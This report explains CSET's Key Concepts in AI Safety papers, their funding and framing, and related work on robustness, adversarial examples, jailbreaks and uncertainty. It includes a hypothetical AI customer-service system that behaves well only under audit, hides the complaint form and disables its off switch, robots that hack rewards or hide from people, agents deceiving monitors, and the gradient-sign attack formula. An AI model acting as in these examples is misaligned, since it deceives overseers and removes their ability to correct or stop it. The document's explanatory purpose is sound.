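# CSET's Key Concepts in AI Safety papers and the risk of misaligned AI

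## CSET, its series and the ideas behind it

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* is a series of five short papers by Tim G. J. Rudner, a machine-learning researcher, and Helen Toner, an AI policy analyst. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, published four of them in 2021 and the last in 2024. Rudner and Toner wrote for policymakers, explaining with almost no mathematics why machine-learning systems fail in ways their builders did not foresee and what researchers were trying to do about it. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a computer learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

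In the same years many researchers used the words "AI safety" for a different worry, that AI systems far more capable than those of 2021 might pursue aims nobody intended and that people might be unable to stop them. Rudner and Toner wrote mostly about systems already in use. Their approach, called the reliability framing in this report (the label is not CSET's), presented AI safety as the task of making existing machine-learning systems work as intended. That framing may have helped policymakers understand the larger worry by giving them the concepts they would need, or it may have drawn their attention away from it and toward more ordinary engineering problems.

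### The think tank and its main funder

CSET opened in January 2019 within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), a CSET primer on machine learning security, opens by describing the centre's purpose as studying the security effects of emerging technology and providing nonpartisan analysis to the policy community. CSET planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing.

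Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation with a programme on what it called potential risks from advanced AI, provided CSET's founding money. The public grant record, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on AI to grow as the technology advanced, and thought the outcome would depend on how well officials understood AI. It also thought that national-security circles confused technological superiority with security. Superiority does not prevent accidents or what Open Philanthropy called emergent effects, such as arms races that no single country set out to start. Open Philanthropy counted both among the most important risks from advanced AI, and wanted policymakers to share that concern.

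Open Philanthropy also had reservations about supporting CSET. It thought advice might be premature, since the risks were "speculative and poorly understood", and that attention to the subject might do harm by provoking regulation too early. Its case for support depended in large part on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

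By August 2021 CSET had another director, Dewey Murdick, and its support had continued to grow. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a further $8 million from January 2021, and Open Philanthropy records $38.92 million over three years from that August. Both grants were for general support rather than particular papers, and both were categorised under risks from advanced AI. With the earlier grant, they total $101.92 million. CSET announced the August increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's figure, and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at over $100 million. Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant of November 2019, for example, provided $2 million for a programme on AI and cybersecurity, which was to include an introduction to accident risk in cyber operations.

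Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the money let his staff look for the problems most relevant to "people in Washington, different agencies and Congress" (*CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*). In its August 2021 announcement, CSET counted the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on AI among the bodies that had cited its research, and reported that former staff were working at the National Security Council and in Congress. This is CSET's own account, and it covers all of the centre's output, more than 120 reports by then, so it gives little evidence of who read the five introductory papers.

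### The authors and the five papers

In 2021 Rudner was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Oxford and a non-resident fellow at CSET. Toner was CSET's director of strategy and a member of its founding team. She had previously advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI.

On September 8, 2021, between the third and fourth papers, Toner joined the board of OpenAI, which released ChatGPT the following year. OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, said in the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2021) that he valued her thinking about AI's long-term risks. The author note in Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* paper on specification (2021), published that December, lists only her CSET post. She left the board before the fifth paper was published. LittleSis, an online database of people in business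 and government, dates the end of her term to November 29, 2023. She is now CSET's executive director. Rudner is an assistant professor of statistics at the University of Toronto, according to CSET's *Tim G. J. Rudner* page.

| Paper | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| An Overview | March 2021 | Three categories of safety problem: robustness, assurance and specification |
| Robustness and Adversarial Examples | March 2021 | Inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model gets them wrong |
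| Interpretability in Machine Learning | March 2021 | Ways to understand why a model produces its outputs |
| Specification in Machine Learning | December 2021 | Conveying to a system what its designers want it to do |
| Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning | June 2024 | Getting a model to report how likely its outputs are to be correct |

Rudner and Toner's fifth *Key Concepts in AI Safety* paper, on uncertainty (2024), opens with ChatGPT, which did not exist when they wrote the first four. Its document number begins with 2022, though, so CSET may have been preparing it for some time.

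### How a machine-learning system learns

A CAPTCHA is a web test in which a visitor clicks the squares that contain, say, a traffic light. Rudner and Toner use it as an example of a task that is fairly easy to describe to a machine. Readers can follow most of what the papers discuss with this example in mind.

A computer stores each square as a list of numbers, three for every pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A *model* is a formula that turns that list into an answer, here a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the square is to contain a traffic light. The formula's adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, start with random values, so the scores are useless at first.

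*Training* is the gradual adjustment of the parameters until the scores are good. It takes a stock of pictures that people have already labelled, and an *objective function*: a mathematical expression of how badly the model is doing on them. The simplest choice would be the share of pictures it gets wrong. In practice designers prefer a measure that responds to small improvements. If a picture does contain a traffic light and the model gives it the score p, the usual penalty is −ln p, so that a score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.30. If there is no traffic light, the penalty is −ln(1 − p). The objective function is the average penalty over all N pictures:

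L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

θ stands for all the parameters, pᵢ is the model's score for picture i, and yᵢ is 1 if that picture contains a traffic light and 0 otherwise. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a small increase or decrease would reduce L. It adjusts them all accordingly and repeats this many thousands of times. For systems that make a series of choices, such as those that play games, designers usually write down a score to maximise instead, and the objective function is then called a *reward function*.

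A *deep neural network* is a model whose formula has many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple further step, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes on the result. The weights are parameters, and an image classifier can easily have tens of millions of them.

Nobody chose any of those weights, so an engineer who can print out every one of them still cannot say why a particular square scored 0.97. Training pushes down the penalty only on the labelled pictures. The designer hopes for good scores on other pictures, such as those taken at night or in snow, and then tests for them. In its web introduction to the overview, CSET contrasts this with aircraft control, where engineers can guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. Machine learning had no method for giving similar guarantees.

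### Alignment, misalignment risk and loss of control

The objective function people write for an AI system may poorly reflect what they want. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. By 2021 researchers used the word in both a broad and a narrow sense. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) used it for steering machine-learning systems in general, as one research area alongside robustness and monitoring. Others used it only for the future problem of how to stop a superintelligent system, one that surpasses people at nearly everything, from turning against them in pursuit of the wrong goals.

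*Misalignment risk* is the risk that a capable AI system pursues aims its designers did not intend, in ways they fail to notice or correct. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Suppose a company wants satisfied customers and trains an AI system to answer them, with an objective function that rewards fewer complaints. A weak system might learn a few soothing phrases that put people off complaining. It is misaligned, but a manager who reads the transcripts will catch it. A much more capable system might discover that it can make the complaint form hard to find, and that it does best by behaving well in any conversation that looks like an audit. Its greater ability makes the misalignment harder to detect, which is what people who worry about misalignment risk have in mind. Now suppose the same system also controls the company's servers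 and passwords. If it can work out that complaints would rise once it was switched off, it may have disabled the off switch by the time managers notice the problem. That would be loss of control, and none of this behaviour requires malice or consciousness.

The last step, which is the contested one, rests on an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both made before 2021. They argued that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot reach the goal once someone turns it off. Whether machine learning would ever produce systems that plan this way was disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on the meaning of the term, still classes Bostrom's and Russell's books as speculative theoretical work.

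### What AI could do in early 2021

No system in early 2021 could have done what the later parts of that story describe. Machine learning was good at classifying images, increasingly good at generating them, and better than the best people at several board games and video games. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from mid-2020, had learned to predict the next word of a text and could write a few plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, with false statements mixed in. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had just predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. CSET also counted driving among the successes, though driverless taxis served very few places. Most systems in daily use did much narrower tasks, such as recommending products and detecting credit card fraud, which Rudner and Toner gave as typical examples. *AI Accidents*, another CSET paper (Arnold and Toner, 2021),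 judged machine learning to be powerful in many ways and "profoundly fragile" in others. Nobody could yet buy a system that would take a goal in plain English and work towards it on a computer, unattended, for hours.

### How the phrase "AI safety" changed its meaning

The meaning of "AI safety" had already broadened by the time CSET used the phrase in a title. One account comes from a researcher who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject in 2021 and later became a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the researcher dates the phrase's adoption to around 2015. By this account, people who feared that AI might cause human extinction wanted respectability for their concern, and got some by extending the label to ordinary engineering, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Machine-learning engineers could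 then call themselves AI safety researchers without thinking about extinction, so the original group needed other terms for its own subject. Some adopted "AI existential safety" and others "AI alignment". According to the 2021 thesis, "AI safety" had until recently been the most common term for technical work on extinction-level risk, but "AI alignment" had overtaken it.

That is one participant's memory, and the claim about motives is hard to check. The wide sense of "AI safety" was well documented by 2021. That January, the blog post *Andrew Critch on Ai Existential Safety* (2021) relayed the AI researcher's definitions of AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks, and of existential safety as an extreme special case with its own difficulties. CSET introduced its series by describing a research area that "focuses on technical solutions to ensure that AI systems operate safely and reliably",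 and set aside matters such as training operators and fitting systems into existing networks. Taken literally, CSET's wording covers both the misread traffic light and the system that disables its own off switch, and has no special term for the second.

Usage has continued to change since then. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* says that "AI safety" is now often shorthand for preventing extinction again, while "alignment" has become the tamer word. It quotes a colleague of the writer who recently explained that he did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse.

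## The overview paper and the DeepMind framework it drew on

*Key Concepts in AI Safety: An Overview*, from March 2021, starts with the point that machine learning lacks the safety guarantees engineers can give for aircraft and cars. Those guarantees draw on control theory, the mathematics of keeping a physical system close to a desired state. CSET writes in its introduction to the paper that many machine-learning systems therefore cannot be used without some risk of failing in a situation nobody foresaw. The risk of serious harm grows as more people use machine learning, especially where safety or security depends on it.

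### What engineers can guarantee

A simple case shows what such a guarantee looks like. Suppose an autopilot halves any error in an aircraft's pitch every second, while gusts of wind add or subtract at most one degree. If xₜ is the error after t seconds and wₜ is the effect of the wind, then

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + wₜ, with |wₜ| ≤ 1

An error of two degrees can be at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 degrees a second later. An aircraft that starts within two degrees of the right pitch therefore stays within two degrees, whatever order the gusts come in. The engineer has proved this for every flight without test flights, provided that the equation describes the aircraft well and the gusts stay within the limit.

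No such equation exists for which pictures contain a traffic light, so people train a model to identify them and have to rely on tests. If the model makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures picked at random, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 0.1 percent. But that limit applies only to pictures from the same source as the test pictures, not to pictures from a country with different traffic lights, where the error rate could be much higher.

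*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gave much the same diagnosis six months after the overview. Programmers can check ordinary software part by part, but a trained model has no such parts, so researchers can test it only case by case, and a short patch will not make it free of errors. As a warning, the paper also cites Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX under pressure from competitors. Two crashes in five months killed 346 people. Engineers had good methods for validating aircraft, but those methods protect nobody when a company has reasons to skip them. CSET's comparison covers only the methods and leaves out the incentives to skip them.

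The gap that CSET described has not closed. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) found that the best models still lacked adequate safety guarantees and sometimes made mistakes on simple problems. The New Lines Institute (2026), another think tank, argued that unreliability had sharply limited the economic value of machine learning by keeping it out of work where a failure would hurt someone. The institute worried about lost benefits as well as accidents. Its argument, like CSET's, does not assume that systems have aims of their own.

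### Three categories, borrowed from DeepMind

CSET sorts the problems into three categories. *Robustness* means a system keeps operating within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings. A driverless car lacks robustness if it misses a stop sign in its first snowfall. *Assurance* means human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. It is lacking if engineers cannot work out why the car keeps braking on an empty road. *Specification* means making the system's behaviour match what its designer intended. Engineers have specified the task badly if they reward the car for short journeys and it learns to cut across cycle lanes.

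These categories came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On September 27, 2018, it launched a safety research blog with the post "Building safe artificial intelligence", by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues. Vika (2018) announced the launch on the forum LessWrong in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* and quoted the post's case for its categories. Ortega and colleagues thought specification, robustness and assurance covered a "sufficiently wide spectrum" to be useful for sorting present and future research, though they expected their views to change.

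Toner used the categories again in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a later CSET brief on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. An endnote credits the breakdown to the DeepMind post and a list of fellowship topics from Open Philanthropy. The series also shows traces of the post. In their December 2021 paper, Rudner and Toner thank Maini for feedback and distinguish between ideal, design and revealed specifications: what the designer wants, what the designer writes down and what the system does. Analytics India Magazine had reported the same distinction from DeepMind's post in *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems*. Rob Alexander of the University of York also credited DeepMind's blog with the terms "ideal" and "revealed" in a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. In *AI and safety*, Alexander (2018)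 pointed out that the problem itself was older and is not restricted to machine learning, or even to software.

DeepMind put specification first, but CSET put it last and published its paper on specification nine months after the papers on the other two categories. The order may not be significant, since robustness is the easiest of the three to explain with pictures. The change to assurance matters more. DeepMind's version covered both monitoring a system and *enforcement*, the ability to interrupt or override it. CSET's definition keeps part of monitoring, because operators must observe a system to analyse it, but omits enforcement. DeepMind also included emergent problems under specification, meaning problems that arise inside a trained system rather than in the objective its designer wrote. CSET's introduction defines specification broadly enough to include them but does not mention them.

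### Understanding without control

Much of the value of understanding a system lies in being able to act on what one finds. Suppose a hospital uses a model to set drug doses, and the nurses can see exactly why it is about to give a patient too much. If the model controls the pump and there is no manual override, the patient still gets the overdose. Nurses who have an override but do not understand what the model is doing are not much better off, because they do not know when to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues also worried that people who cannot tell when to trust a system may defer to it and "cede too much control".

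Stopping most AI systems of early 2021 was not a research problem, because somebody could unplug the machine. It becomes one when a system, like the imagined complaint handler, has both a reason and the means to disable its off switch. If CSET had included enforcement in its definition of assurance, policymakers would have encountered loss of control almost automatically. Under the definitions CSET used, readers have to reach that idea through specification, by reasoning that no designer wants a system that resists correction. That reasoning is sound, but it is a lot to expect of someone new to the field.

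Treating control as part of specification also leaves out a safeguard for when specification fails. Google DeepMind's plan for much more capable systems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), relies on monitoring and access control to limit the harm even if a model is misaligned. In the plan, interpretability and uncertainty estimation, both subjects of later papers in CSET's series, are ways to make these measures work better. An official who had learned only that operators should understand their systems would not know which measures to ask for.

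CSET's restriction to technical problems does not explain the omission of control. The restriction excludes training the person who presses the stop button, but designing a system that will reliably stop is technical work. CSET probably did not decide to keep the idea out, since Arnold and Toner defined assurance to include control when they used the categories in their July 2021 brief.

### Why researchers chose practical accidents

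By 2021, explaining AI safety through ordinary failures had a well-known precedent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The six researchers, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, observed that public discussion had concentrated on extreme cases such as a superintelligent system with the wrong objective. They thought this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that accidents could be discussed productively without such cases. They preferred problems that researchers could begin experimenting on at once, and expected the same problems to become more important as AI improved.

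Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot as their running example. Its designers may have written the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase to finish sooner (a *side effect*) or switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess (*reward hacking*). The designers may instead know what they want but be unable to check it often enough, a problem Amodei and colleagues call *scalable oversight*. For instance, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask about every object. Even if the objective is right, the learning may go wrong. The robot might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or take habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous. Most of these problems fit CSET's categories easily, but scalable oversight does not, because it concerns how much human attention a system needs. That attention can run short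 even when the designer's intention is clear and the system is easy to understand.

Amodei and colleagues used household examples such as vases and mops, but they also considered whether people could keep control of AI systems. They noted that machines which directly run industrial processes can do harm that people "cannot necessarily correct or oversee", whereas a system that only makes recommendations has less opportunity to do harm. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. They also described making sure that an agent does not block a person from shutting it down as "an interesting problem in its own right", and cited earlier work on it.

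Their technical discussion of side effects shows how quickly the subject of control comes up. One simple remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings:

score = reward for the task − λ · d(sᵢ, s₀)

Here s₀ is the state of the office at the start, sᵢ is its state now, d measures the distance between them and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This penalty gives the robot a reason to resist every change, including changes that people make. If a worker moves a chair, the robot gains by moving it back. A better version compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it, which is also a problem when designing an off switch.

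Another remedy is to penalise the robot for having too much influence. Amodei and colleagues considered a measure called *empowerment*, which measures, in bits, how precisely an agent's choices determine what happens next. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts the power to a million homes. They concluded that the idea would not work as it stood, but thought variants were worth exploring.

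The practical problems did not necessarily cover everything that goes wrong in practice either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for aspects of each that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

### What a paper for researchers could include

Two of the six, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, also wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Hendrycks and one other researcher. That paper, from September 2021, went much further into long-term risks. It defined its subject as research with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks", and concentrated on cases where greater capability could make systems less safe. CSET's introduction instead ties the growth of risk to wider use. If use is what matters, a country can limit its exposure by keeping machine learning out of power stations and hospitals. That may not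 be enough if capability matters too, because a single system in a laboratory may become more dangerous with each improvement.

Hendrycks and colleagues' four categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and the conditions around a system, such as cybersecurity, which different versions of the paper call systemic safety or external safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts this wider scope with that of *Concrete Problems*. Alignment covers much of what CSET calls specification, and both the Hendrycks paper and Rudner and Toner's December paper use the example of a boat in a video game that earned points by going round in circles and catching fire instead of finishing the race. But CSET judges behaviour by the designer's intentions, while Hendrycks and colleagues judge it by human values and point out that a company's goals may not serve the public even when its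 system pursues them faithfully.

They also described how a system might come to deceive the people monitoring it. An agent trained to win human approval may get more of it by giving a false impression than by doing the work, and an agent that plans well could hide this. As precedents, they cited simple digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" when they detected a test, and cars that Volkswagen designed to evade emissions monitors. Neither is a machine-learning system deceiving its operators, and the paper calls covert behaviour by future agents "conceivable". The argument was based on incentives, and there was little direct evidence for it at the time.

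| Subject | CSET's introduction, March 2021 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | Robustness | Distributional shift | Robustness, including rare extreme events |
| A faulty objective | Specification | Side effects, reward hacking | Alignment |
| Understanding the system | Assurance | An idea for making an agent's goal easy to infer | Monitoring, including honest outputs and hidden functions |
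| Stopping or overriding it | No mention | Shutdown, as a separate problem | Knowing when to override or stop it |
| Evading human oversight | No mention | A robot that hides from people | Agents that deceive to win approval |
| Gaining power or influence | No mention | Penalties on influence | Power-seeking as an unintended goal |

Not every "no mention" in the table should be read as a decision to avoid the subject. CSET was introducing the field to people who might never have heard of an objective function, and had other papers to follow. Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be technical researchers and had many more pages, yet their discussion of alignment covers self-preservation and power-seeking in one sentence and a line in a diagram. Explaining to an official why a program might seek power takes several disputable steps, which a short introduction could reasonably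 leave out. Amodei and colleagues had also given a respectable reason for beginning with practical problems.

Lack of space is a poor explanation for why CSET left control out of its description of assurance. CSET needed only to add "and controlled" to "analyzed and understood", and policymakers can see why a machine should have an off switch without any training in machine learning. Since CSET restored the idea within four months, carelessness or a wish to lead into the paper on interpretability seems more likely than a wish to keep readers from thinking about loss of control. Either way, the introduction's definition of safety included people's ability to understand their machines but omitted their ability to stop them.

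## Robustness and uncertainty: the papers of March 2021 and 2024

A model's wrong answer does most damage when the model is confident of it. A doctor may send a sick patient home if the model reports "healthy, 99 percent", but will order another test if it reports "healthy, 55 percent". Rudner and Toner's robustness paper of March 2021 explains why models get unfamiliar or altered inputs wrong. Their uncertainty paper of June 2024 examines whether a model can at least signal that it is likely to be wrong.

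### Inputs unlike the training data

Neural networks often do well on inputs that were not in their training data. CSET's robustness paper gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. It will probably work on colour pictures too, but it will not recognise a fish if its training data contained none. The example illustrates *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system is trained on and the data it processes in use.

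What the network does with the fish is worse than failing to recognise it. A classifier of this kind works out a raw score for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two answers, the formula is

p(cat) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a is the raw score for "cat" and b the raw score for "dog". Suppose the fish happens to score 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The network then gives a 95 percent probability that the fish is a cat. It has no way to express "neither". Rudner and Toner make the same point with a machine that reads handwritten zip codes and comes across a squashed bug. Adding a "none of the above" option does not solve the problem, because someone would have to train the model on examples of everything else in the world.

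Engineers can prepare for a shift they expect. If a company has trained a driverless car in San Francisco and plans to sell it in Boston, it can collect pictures of snowy roads first. Shifts that nobody expected cause the trouble, and people are poor at guessing which ones will matter. Removing all the colour from a picture seems like a big change to a person but may hardly affect the network. Other changes are too small for a person to see but make its answer wrong.

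### Inputs that someone has altered

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a Google network had labelled a panda with 57.7 percent confidence and changed it too slightly for a person to notice. The network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

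Their method is training turned round. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty L. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to increase L. For each number in the picture, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty, and how steeply. This list of slopes is called the *gradient*, written ∇L. The attacker ignores the steepness, keeps only the sign of each slope (+1 or −1), and moves every number by the same small amount ε in the direction that makes the penalty worse:

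x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest change in a pixel's value an ordinary image file can record.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. The attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each input with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, so 10,000 changes add 2. If the score rises from −1 to 1, the model's probability of a traffic light, calculated with the standard logistic function, rises from 27 percent to 73 percent.

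Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02, a hundred times less than the best-aimed changes. So a tester who adds random specks to pictures and sees no errors has learned very little about what an attacker could do. The effect of aimed changes also grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, even the best-aimed changes would add only 0.02, but a photograph has far more than 10,000 numbers.

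Goodfellow and colleagues thought this arithmetic also explained the weakness of deep networks, which designers keep close to linear to make them easier to train. If they were right, a picture and its altered copy should usually lie in a single region where the network behaves like the simple model above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this five years later and found that the two usually lay in different regions, and that the network bent more sharply in the attacker's direction than in a random one. So although the attack works, this explanation of it is at best incomplete.

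An attacker can also fool a classifier without tampering with a digital file. OpenAI publicised research in which altered pictures still fooled a classifier after being printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, discusses a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. The researchers were interested in military uses, where mistaking a weapon for a harmless object would be worse.

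### Why defences kept failing

The best-known defence is *adversarial training*. Engineers generate altered pictures during training, give them the correct labels and train the model on those as well, producing new ones as the model changes. Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, set out the aim as a formula in a keynote for the US standards agency, NIST:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

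The inner part finds the most damaging change δ within a permitted set Δ, and the outer part finds parameters θ that perform well against that change. Madry recommended thinking about this in terms of control theory. The set Δ resembles the limit on gusts in the autopilot calculation, because any guarantee about the system holds only within that limit. The autopilot's engineer could prove what the worst gust would do, but for a large network the computer usually finds a bad change without proving that there isn't a worse one.

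Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to reduce one type of network's error rate on altered pictures of handwritten digits from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. The network's average confidence on the altered digits it still got wrong was 81.4 percent, so the confidence score would have given users little warning of these errors.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) noted that adversarial training makes a model considerably more expensive to train and less accurate on ordinary pictures. The month CSET published its robustness paper, *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) reported that the method caused new kinds of errors in robot controllers. A company that sells a robot for ordinary warehouses may reasonably decide that protection against a rare attacker is not worth more frequent collisions.

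Researchers published many other defences, and other researchers broke them. One reason is that the inventor of a defence tests it against existing attacks, while a real attacker studies the defence first. Another is that testing is easy to get wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many defences, described one from a leading computer security conference. The model was 92 percent accurate on ordinary pictures. When he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of them, accuracy rose to 100 percent. A working attack would have lowered the accuracy, so this test was no evidence that the defence was good.

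By 2023 some methods did offer narrow mathematical guarantees. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, described one of the best, which guaranteed correct answers on 77.8 percent of a standard set of photographs if the attacker made only a tiny change. When the permitted change was three times as large, though still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6 percent. The best unprotected models scored 91 percent on unaltered photographs. A guarantee about small changes to pixels does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on a stop sign.

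Go is a good test of whether more capable systems are more robust, because a Go program is built to withstand an opponent. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays better than any person. Their program used less than 14 percent of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and beat it in 97 percent of games. The result covers only Go, but it makes it hard to argue that superhuman skill brings robustness.

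Language models have a form of the same weakness. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. More capable models did better on older attacks and on naturally confusing pictures, but resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with ability in the same way. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported breaking twelve recently published defences for language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them. By 2026 developers were also using separate classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of their strongest models. These classifiers make an attack slower and more expensive, but no developer has shown that they will stop every determined expert.

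### What good confidence would look like

Models could do less harm when they make mistakes if they warned people that they might be wrong. Rudner and Toner imagine a chatbot that displays a confidence score beside each answer, or a car that sounds an alarm in a situation it cannot handle. Dietterich (2024) described in a lecture how a classifier can abstain when it is unsure, so that it can be very accurate on the cases it does answer and a person can handle the rest. All of these measures depend on the model's confidence estimates being accurate.

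*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. If a model examines pictures of retinas and gives an 80 percent chance of disease to each of a hundred patients, about eighty of them should have the disease. A common way to measure the mismatch is to group the answers by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

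calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 75 right, and another 100 at 60 percent confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05. Each group makes up half of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.10. The model is overconfident in both groups, and more so where a user would trust it most.

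A model can have low calibration error and still be uninformative. If 30 percent of a clinic's patients have the disease, a model that gives every patient a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor tell who is sick. Low error in one clinic also doesn't guarantee low error in the next, which may have a different camera. Rudner and Toner thought researchers had done surprisingly little work on whether a model's uncertainty estimates stay reliable on new kinds of data.

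The probabilities that an ordinary classifier produces are a poor guide to how reliable its answers are. Its designers trained it mainly to get the right answer, so a score of 99.9 percent need not be more reliable than one of 95 percent. As Rudner and Toner acknowledge in a note, the training penalty −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, does punish confident mistakes. But it applies only to the training pictures, so it doesn't teach the model how to score kinds of pictures it never saw in training, such as fish.

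### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

Rudner and Toner sort the remedies into four groups. One group, which they call *deterministic methods*, trains a single model to give uncertain predictions on chosen examples. For instance, engineers might show the cat-and-dog network thousands of pictures of furniture and reward it for a score near 50 percent. The network will then give suitably uncertain scores for chairs. It may do the same for fish, but this isn't guaranteed because it wasn't trained on them.

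An *ensemble* is several models that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting values. The average of their answers is the prediction, and the spread is the measure of uncertainty. Five models might give an ordinary cat probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 of being a cat, with a standard deviation of 0.014. They might give a goldfish 0.95, 0.20, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.28, which clearly signals uncertainty. Ensembles often work well in practice, though training five models takes about five times as much computation as training one. Ensembles fail when the models share a mistake. If all five have learned to identify cats by their whiskers, they will all confidently label a catfish as a cat.

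*Bayesian methods* start from the fact that many different settings of the parameters would fit the training data about equally well. Instead of choosing one setting, they give each a probability and average over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

D is the training data, and p(θ | D) is the probability of the parameters θ given that data. An ensemble is a rough version of this calculation that uses five settings of the parameters instead of all of them. The exact Bayesian calculation would represent the model's uncertainty accurately, but no computer can carry it out for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers use approximations that don't guarantee accuracy. Even the exact calculation would depend on its starting assumptions. For example, if every setting of the parameters can only label an input as a cat or a dog, averaging over them can't identify a fish.

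*Conformal prediction* comes with a guarantee. Suppose a weather service has 99 past forecasts of the day's highest temperature that it did not use to build its model. It lists the sizes of their errors from smallest to largest, and the 95th is 3°F. If the model predicts 85°F for tomorrow, the service announces a range of 82°F to 88°F. If tomorrow is the same sort of day as the others, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined list. There is therefore at least a 95 percent chance that the error is no larger than 3°F and the actual high falls within the range. The argument works for any model, though a bad one would produce wide ranges.

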